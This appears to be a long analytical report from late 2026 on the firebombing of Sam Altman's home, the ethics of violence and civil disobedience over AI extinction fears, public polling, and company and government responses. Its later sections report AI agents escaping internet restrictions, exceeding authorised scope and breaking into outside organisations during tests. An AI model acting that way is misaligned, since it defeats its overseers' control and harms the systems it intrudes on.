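Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report from court documents that he opposed AI and had written about its supposed risk to humanity and the extinction he thought was coming. This fear was therefore likely part of his motive, but no court has yet made a finding on it.

Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was in a mental health crisis. At a bail hearing in May, they said he had no criminal history, had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had sought treatment for psychosis, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. The prosecutor replied that Moreno-Gama had planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously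 ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

According to Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, police were investigating in June whether he had help, though they had not established that anyone helped him. On 8 July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of a trial. His lawyer said the defence was not seeking diversion for now, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors have to show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

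If the defence is right about the psychosis, he may be excused because of his illness, not because of any fact about AI.

Accounts of the attack often mention two other shootings that month. On 12 April police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a weapon after a possible gunshot near Altman's home. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident was unrelated and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted the house. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that a few days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a data centre, and left a note objecting to data centres. People oppose data centres for many local reasons, so the note doesn't show that the shooter feared human extinction.

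### The critics' challenge

*AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an opinion piece in The Dossier, counts the gunshot of 12 April as a second attack on Altman. OpenAI disputes this, but the piece's main argument doesn't depend on it. The piece accepts that the campaign groups sincerely condemn violence, but questions whether their reasoning forbids it. If a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, extinction is the largest harm, and petitions and laws may fail, then the warners' ideology seems to have "no logical ceiling on justified action".

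In 2023, Yudkowsky addressed whether belief in the danger could excuse private violence, although the piece claims that no prominent figure has. He rejected violence by individuals as useless and called only for enforcement by states. A critic can still ask what he would say if violence did work.

Other movements face the same question. In 1994 Paul Hill, a former minister, killed a Florida doctor who performed abortions and the volunteer escorting him. Hill claimed to be defending unborn children. The judge didn't let him argue this to the jury, and the main anti-abortion organisations condemned him, although they too believed that abortion kills innocent people on a vast scale. The size of a harm is only one of several things that matter when someone claims to be acting in defence, so these organisations could condemn Hill without being inconsistent, contrary to what the critics' argument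 implies.

### The tests for defensive harm

Most philosophers who write about self-defence and the defence of others apply tests much like those of just-war theory: proportionality, necessity and a reasonable chance of success. The target must also be liable, meaning he has done something to lose his usual right not to be harmed. Many add that the threat must be imminent. The Dossier's argument concerns only proportionality. An attack meant to stop a threat to everyone might easily pass that test, but it would still be wrong if it failed the others.

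**Success.** An attack on an executive fails this test whatever one believes about the danger, because it would not stop AI development. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within a week, and neither OpenAI nor its competitors stopped work. A company's knowledge and computers don't depend on one person, and other companies would carry on regardless.

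Expected-value reasoning doesn't rescue the attack either. Suppose it discredits the people asking for regulation, and so raises the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is

0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives

on top of anyone the attacker kills. The more lives are at stake, the worse it is to make the danger even slightly greater. If nobody can tell whether the effect would be good or bad, what remains is the harm to the victims.

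An attack can't be necessary, because it would do nothing useful. Nearly any peaceful course would do at least as well, even one that will probably fail, and the failure of peaceful methods would not make violence effective. This is true even for someone who is certain of the danger.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to defensive harm by being morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, even if they mean well. On his account, though, nobody is liable to a harm that does nothing to avert the threat. Even someone certain of the danger therefore can't use this account to justify attacking the head of an AI company because, as noted above, the attack wouldn't avert it. The executive may still be answerable to a court or a regulator, for example. A fire also endangers relatives, guards and neighbours, who aren't responsible for what the company does.

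The imminence test is less decisive. Philosophers sometimes imagine a kidnapper who plans to kill his prisoner in a week, but she can escape only today. Most would let her use force now, because waiting would leave her defenceless. Someone convinced that the chance to stop AI is closing could claim to be in the same position. But the prisoner knows who will kill her and that force would free her. An AI takeover would come only after many further decisions by companies, governments and voters, any of whom could change course.

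### Private judgement and fair procedures

The tests also assume that the person applying them has the facts right. In 2016 Bostrom and two colleagues, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, described what they called the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who takes it is likely to be the one who has most overestimated its benefits. Suppose that 10,000 people share the same fear, and that each has a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly deciding that violence would help. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

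1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

even though each of them is very reliable.

A person's certainty that he isn't making this mistake gives other people no reason to excuse him, because everyone who makes it would claim the same certainty. This argument may not persuade him. The replies about success and necessity are more likely to, because they don't dispute the danger.

The philosopher John Locke thought that people need a common judge because they are biased in their own cases. Citizens who disagree about AI can vote, sue, campaign and stand for office. Anyone who imposes his own verdict by force claims an authority over others that he wouldn't let them have over him. Suppose one man thinks violence is justified because he is certain that AI will cause extinction, and another is equally certain that superintelligence would cure most diseases, so a pause would let millions of people die.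 By the first man's reasoning, the second could attack people who campaign for a pause. Each would say the other is wrong about the facts, and they live under the same laws so that neither settles the disagreement by killing.

The duty to obey the law depends on reasonably fair procedures, and few philosophers think anyone owes obedience to a tyranny. But a country that elects its legislators and passes AI safety laws, even weak ones, is not a tyranny. Where the procedures are unfair, an attacker would still have to pass the other tests.

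### Radical flanks and backlash

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, said violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for", according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). It said Moreno-Gama had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, and that a moderator had warned him about one of them, but that he had no other part in the group. After the attack, a moderator began deleting the messages as part of a routine ban, but stopped when they realised investigators might need them.

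Stop AI, a separate group, said that he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes. The group described its leaders as deeply committed to non-violence and said it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025, according to Duffy, in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. These are the groups' own accounts, and both groups had an obvious interest in distancing themselves from him. But the forum's rule against speaking about violence, as reported, is some evidence that Stop AI's commitment to non-violence was sincere.

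Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, fears that such attacks will make a peaceful movement look bad. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy it is "not unusual" for a movement to produce a radical flank, a faction that uses more extreme methods than the rest. He said outbursts by such factions have sometimes made moderates more credible, and that the movement against AI was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its fringe.

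Some research supports each man. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that people who read about a movement's radical faction became more favourable to its moderate one, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. But the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white American voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, probably enough to defeat the Democrats, the party more sympathetic to the protesters' cause, in that year's presidential election. Neither study concerned an attempt to kill someone, which is likely to put people off more than a riot or a broken window. When moderates do gain support, it is partly because they visibly reject the radicals.

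Backlash is likely but not certain, so the case against violence should not rest on it alone. McAdam was describing a historical pattern, not recommending it. Using a person's death to win attention would also treat that person as a tool of publicity, which is not an act of defence.

### Responsibility for rhetoric

Altman wrote after the attack that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He had first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him, which he called "incendiary", a word he later took back. No evidence has emerged that the profile played any part. In the first days after an attack, people easily blame speech they already disliked.

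Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, then said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected publicly. He condemned the violence but thought that lumping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting they shouldn't voice their concerns was bad for public debate. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe softened his objection and said that Lehane had acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI.

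In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Similarly, the US Supreme Court has since 1969 protected even the advocacy of violence, unless the speaker means to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Hinton's 10% estimate and the 2023 statement on extinction fall far short of incitement. Altman signed the statement, so if repeating the warning were enough to make someone share responsibility for the attack, he would share it too.

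Moral responsibility can extend further than legal responsibility. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism, thinks AI leaders must be open about their technology's risks but should avoid "doomerism", and wants the public account of AI to rest on "facts and not fear". This is hard to follow literally, because a sincere estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone will frighten people however calmly someone states it. But speakers can avoid claiming more certainty than they have, calling individual executives murderers, or telling people that every peaceful method has failed. That last claim is false, and it does the most to make violence look necessary.

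The companies' own promotion may also contribute, as the title of the GW Program on Extremism's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) suggests. A company that tells people its product will transform their lives whether they like it or not gives them a reason to feel powerless.

### Anti-technology narratives online

In November 2026 the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, published a study by Abrams of how hostility to technology spreads on social media. *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* distinguishes movements whose whole aim is to destroy a technology, or industrial society itself, from older extremist groups that use complaints about technology for other ends. It traces the first kind to Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who thought the industrial system was beyond human control and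 people were badly adapted to it. PauseAI has a much narrower aim, which is to delay one kind of AI until safety measures catch up.

The study argues from chosen examples that such content may open a path towards violence. Examples can show that the material exists and how a path might work, but not how many people see it without ever hurting anyone, or whether those who turn violent would have done so anyway. The study also cites a survey that found "a robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. A general distrust of society could produce both, and very few people who tell a pollster they support violence ever commit any.

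Evidence of this kind could easily lead officials to suspect too many people. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, warns against "over-securitising legitimate concerns about technology" after the attacks. If the police treated everyone who fears extinction as a suspect, they would be watching many thousands of peaceful people, including a fair number of AI researchers. They might also make violence more likely. PauseAI argues that people with real worries and no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. This is plausible, although as a campaign group PauseAI has an interest in making the argument.

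### Hunger strikes and blocked doors

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to ask the company to stop racing towards more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's head to promise to stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. A hunger strike puts moral pressure on a company but endangers only the striker, and it usually breaks no law.

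Members of Stop AI have blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested several of them. That November, someone from the public defender's office walked onstage while Altman was speaking to serve him a subpoena to testify in their case. PauseAI keeps within the law, and after the attack in April 2026, Fournes promised to "double down" on "peaceful, lawful advocacy".

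Blocking a door is civil disobedience, which Rawls defined in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. The protesters act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they still respect the law in general. An arsonist who runs away does neither. Rawls thought such disobedience justified, in a nearly just society, under roughly these conditions:

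- The protesters oppose a serious and clear injustice.
- They have already made ordinary appeals in good faith, without success.
- The legal order could survive if every group with an equally good case did the same.
- The protest is a sensible way to advance their aim.

A blockade over AI has the most trouble meeting the first condition. Rawls was mainly thinking of plain violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, and people who disagree about the risk of extinction will disagree about whether there is any injustice. The protesters can answer that it is unjust to impose even a modest chance of death on people who never agreed to it. Whether a blockade meets the second condition is also disputable, because appeals to legislators have already produced AI safety laws in several American states.

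Peter Singer, in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973), allows people to disobey the law to ask the majority to reconsider a question it has neglected. This argument suits the AI protesters better, because they need only show that the public hasn't properly considered the danger. They can make that appeal by holding a short sit-in and waiting for the police. A blockade meant to keep a company closed until it gives in is harder to defend on these grounds, because the protesters would be trying to force a decision they haven't persuaded the public to make.

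## How the public, companies and governments have responded

Protesters who want the majority to reconsider a neglected danger should first find out what the majority thinks. By autumn 2026 most Americans had heard the warnings about AI. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of 1,277 adults said they had followed the news that large AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Most were also worried, though how worried they appear depends a good deal on the question asked.

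### What Americans are afraid of

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% may include people who think extinction is very unlikely, since someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly answer "somewhat concerned".

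The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September and asked how large the risk from AI was. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but this can't be converted into a p(doom), because "moderate" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. The 17% is also hard to take literally, because many people who thought extinction almost certain would presumably have stopped saving for retirement.

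In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, also considers human misuse the greater danger for the next year or two.

Much of this fear predates the warnings of September. In February, 63% of Americans told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) got 71% for a similar question in May, and the Associated Press and the research centre NORC got 64% in late September (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The three polls used different wording and methods, so the small differences between them mean little, but they show no sign of a jump. Quinnipiac also found that 53% of people expect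 AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March.

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three points about one time in nine.

Older polls are even harder to compare. In May 2023, Quinnipiac asked 1,819 adults to choose whether AI would threaten or help humanity. 54% said it would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). Respondents to Quinnipiac's 2026 poll could say they were somewhat concerned and still expect benefits, so the difference between 54% and 73% doesn't measure how much fear has grown.

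People outside the United States also fear losing control of AI. Naked Science and Russian Field surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online from 3 to 6 November 2026, and about 59% said such fears were justified, while 31% said they were exaggerated. Older Russians were the most worried, whereas in the AP-NORC poll Americans under 30 were more worried than those over 60.

### How support changes with the question

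Polls can find a large majority for a pause, or rather little support for one, depending on what other answers people can choose. Most of the AP-NORC figures are about speed, and someone can think AI is developing too fast without wanting the government to act. Reports easily miss this distinction. For example, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) says that 70% of people under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", though the question was only whether it is developing too fast.

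The highest figure for a pause comes from a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group that organised the 2023 letter. Just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them must have supported both a pause and slow development. People often agree with several sensible-sounding proposals when they don't have to choose between them.

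| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | US adults, 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds in favour | Future of Life Institute |
| Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults, 13–15 September 2026 | Pause development to reduce the risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know | Blaze Media |
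| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, to 20 September 2026 | Whether slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
| AP-NORC | US adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times; Pointer |
| Quinnipiac | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Which of four options on pace comes closest to their view | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |

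The Politico and Quinnipiac results are two weeks apart. Public First found 48% support for a pause when the main alternative was to continue, while Quinnipiac found 30% support for stopping when people could also choose to slow down. Most likely, many people want AI slowed or stopped and will pick whichever option the pollster offers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, supports this reading. Very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely, and the most common preference was to slow down.

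China has a similar effect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Yet most people in the CBS poll, taken the same week, thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Only the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had to choose which goal comes first when the two conflict, but supporters of a race can quote the CBS result just as accurately.

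Regulation gets the broadest support. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. This question is better than most of its kind because it mentions a drawback, but it doesn't mention that the standards might also delay a cure or help a rival. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. That is closer to the ban people demanded in 2025, but opposing what companies do is a weaker position than wanting a worldwide legal ban, let alone wanting other countries to use force to uphold it.

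### How much voters care

It is easy to tell a pollster that a danger is serious. The midterm elections of 3 November gave people a chance to act on that concern, but CBS News's (2026) account of the exit polls doesn't mention AI. It attributes the Democrats' victory to the cost of living and to the unpopularity of Trump, his tariffs and the war with Iran.

AI did matter to voters when it came to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one, and that large majorities opposed having one built in their community. CBS says this helped the Democrats because most opponents of data centres voted for them, but that doesn't follow. Most voters opposed data centres and Democrats did well nationally, so the two groups would overlap heavily even if the issue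 hadn't changed any votes. Most Republicans also opposed data centres and still voted Republican.

Someone who objects to a noisy building next door isn't necessarily afraid of extinction, so the exit polls are very weak evidence of how many votes the fear of superintelligence changed. Questions about people's own communities get strong answers because people can picture the harm and know whom to blame.

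Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, according to Pointer, while 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A party could probably win some trust on the issue, and activists have noticed. Hart Research polled 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states between 26 October and 3 November. Segye Ilbo's *미 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"* reports that 88% wanted the next Democratic presidential candidate to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year in office, and 83% wanted the candidate to refuse money from AI companies.

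A group that campaigns for AI regulation presented these numbers to Democratic strategists on 7 November, and an organiser said that people left convinced 2028 would be "the AI election". Primary voters are more committed than the general public, so the numbers are a better guide to the next Democratic primary than to opinion across the country. Waiting for that election would also be slow, because the next president takes office in January 2029, about 16 months after the year Hinton gave Congress runs out.

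### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People who put present harms first have long suspected that public fear of extinction draws attention away from those harms. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made an early version of this argument in May 2023 in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, their reply to the one-sentence statement on extinction. They argued that a technology's greatest risks usually come from people who use it to gather power and wealth, and that concentrating on extinction might make these more likely dangers worse. The Nature editorial the following month asked people to talk about "actual risks" instead. Price recounts that the Washington Post then quoted critics who said students of AI doom were obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". The socialist magazine Jacobin was still making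 this criticism in September 2026.

The claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms depends on several steps of cause and effect, though it sounds obvious because attention is limited. Swoboda and colleagues set it out as a formal argument, in which talk of extinction has certain effects, such as more hype and investment in AI, and these effects distract people from present harms. For each supposed effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They doubt that the talk caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the money then made people worry about where AI was heading. They add that companies have recently shown strong concern about immediate harms, since these can damage their brands.

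Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract individuals from those harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

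Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how serious it would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who had just read about extinction should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change after reading about extinction | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
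| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

P is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing 69 hypotheses across the three studies. With that many tests, a 5% threshold would produce three or four false findings on average even if the headlines had no effect.

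The headlines clearly made people more worried about catastrophe. Only one of the six results for immediate harms went in the direction the critics predict. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the seriousness of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. A critic could fairly complain that the paper's title leaves this out. But Study 3 was larger and didn't reproduce the drop. Its unadjusted P of 0.45 implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.18 points and a rise of 0.40. It is therefore still possible that the headlines distract people slightly from immediate harms, but a large effect is unlikely, at least right after reading a few headlines. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

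Some readers have drawn too much from this. The forum essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself said more cautiously, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present problems.

The main limitation of the experiments is that participants did not have to choose between dangers. Someone who rated one danger an 8 could give another the same rating. By contrast, a legislative committee with ten hearings a year has to drop a hearing on one subject to add one on another, and a foundation faces the same choice with its grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, saying that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens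 to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

To test whether the warnings have driven present harms off the agenda, researchers could count hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after a burst of warnings, and compare AI with a subject that had no such burst. Until someone does, the best evidence about governments is indirect. The official texts that Guo and Zhang collected date from 2023 to 2025, after the extinction statement had made headlines around the world, and they are mostly about product certificates, employment, finance and content labels. This suggests that the warnings did not drive present harms off the agenda, though the texts might have contained even more about those harms without the warnings.

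The public seems concerned about both losing control of AI and harm to workers. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

### What the companies did

In September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, agreed that it was time to pace AI development. That agreement didn't commit them to a date or a limit, so it is more useful to look at what the companies stopped doing.

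Of the AI companies, OpenAI halted the most work. In August it announced a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Pointer reports that it also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns and postponed the public share sale it had planned for that year.

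Cancelling a finished model is a sacrifice for a company with investors to satisfy, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But the decision was also partly commercial. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and customers would be unlikely to pay for an agent that does what they have told it not to do.

In its safety policy of February 2026, Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge to pause development as a whole. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. At the end of August, however, it reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. This pause was much narrower than the one it had originally pledged. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests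 that the pause, whatever it achieved for safety, didn't noticeably slow the company down.

The actions of people who reject the alarm also don't always match their public statements. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, but he said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. By that account, Meta had done more than some companies whose leaders endorsed a slowdown. Two months later, Meta's chief AI officer, Wang, issued his warning about superintelligence but announced no change at the company. Huang has been more consistent, and Nvidia has continued to sell chips to all frontier model developers that can legally buy them.

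The pauses of 2026 show that companies can stop when they want to, which some people had doubted. But all of them were short or partial, and each company decided alone when to begin its pause and what would count as safe enough to end it. Rivals couldn't check any of this from outside, so these pauses differ from the coordinated one that Scher or the Future of Life Institute has in mind.

### What governments did

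Trump has dismissed the fears as a hoax and rejected calls for more regulation, arguing that the United States has to keep its lead over China. Even so, on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. Huang's Nvidia and Amodei's Anthropic both signed, which suggests that the accord requires little of them, since the two men disagree about almost everything else in this debate.

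Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the US government had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither step limits what anyone may build. The channel could still be valuable if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems and each government had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. It would also give the two governments a starting point if they ever wanted to count each other's chips.

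Some members of Congress have demanded much more. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, proposed a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence. In November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari said that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, and that this "can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The concern crosses party lines, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, has also called for federal action.

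None of these demands had become law by mid-November. Pointer wrote in October that no AI bill was likely to advance soon, because Congress was in recess before the elections. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and the Democrats' success may help Sanders and Ansari get hearings. But Trump can veto a ban, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, which would require many Republican votes. In the Politico poll, 44% of people on the right favoured a pause and 40% wanted to continue, so Republican legislators would have no clear signal from their own voters.

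Milder laws are more likely to pass. A bill requiring independent safety standards would have the support of the 86% in Quinnipiac's poll, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act already has a sponsor from each party.

### Warnings, incidents and elections

Timing helps to separate the causes of these responses, because a warning cannot cause a response that came before it. OpenAI's August pause came before Coxon resigned and Amodei wrote his essay, but only weeks after the company discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Its September pause came within days after another breach. Anthropic's August pause came after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. An incident is the obvious trigger for all three pauses.

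Blaze Media says that warnings from Anthropic's employees prompted Amodei to ask for a slowdown. Those warnings may have affected when he published, but at least part of his argument came from the incident at Hugging Face, because the swarm he describes is a more capable version of the one there.

The 2023 letter called for a pause based on a warning alone, and no company joined. In 2026, after incidents had occurred, two of the companies it had been addressed to voluntarily paused some of their work. The comparison is rough because the models of 2026 are also far more dangerous than those of 2023. Earlier warnings may also have influenced the response. Without years of argument about agents that deceive their overseers, OpenAI might have treated the break-in as an ordinary software fault, much as LeCun does, and only repaired the package store.

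The experts' warnings have had the most influence on the demands in Congress for a ban. Sanders cites Hinton, and Ansari asks how many more engineers and scientists need to speak out before Congress regulates the industry. Voters' anger at data centres has more to do with noise and cost, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge has more to do with competition.

The White House accord is the hardest response to explain. It followed the break-ins and the warnings, and came five weeks before an election, when two thirds of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Because the accord isn't binding, the break-ins, the warnings or the election could each have been enough to prompt it.
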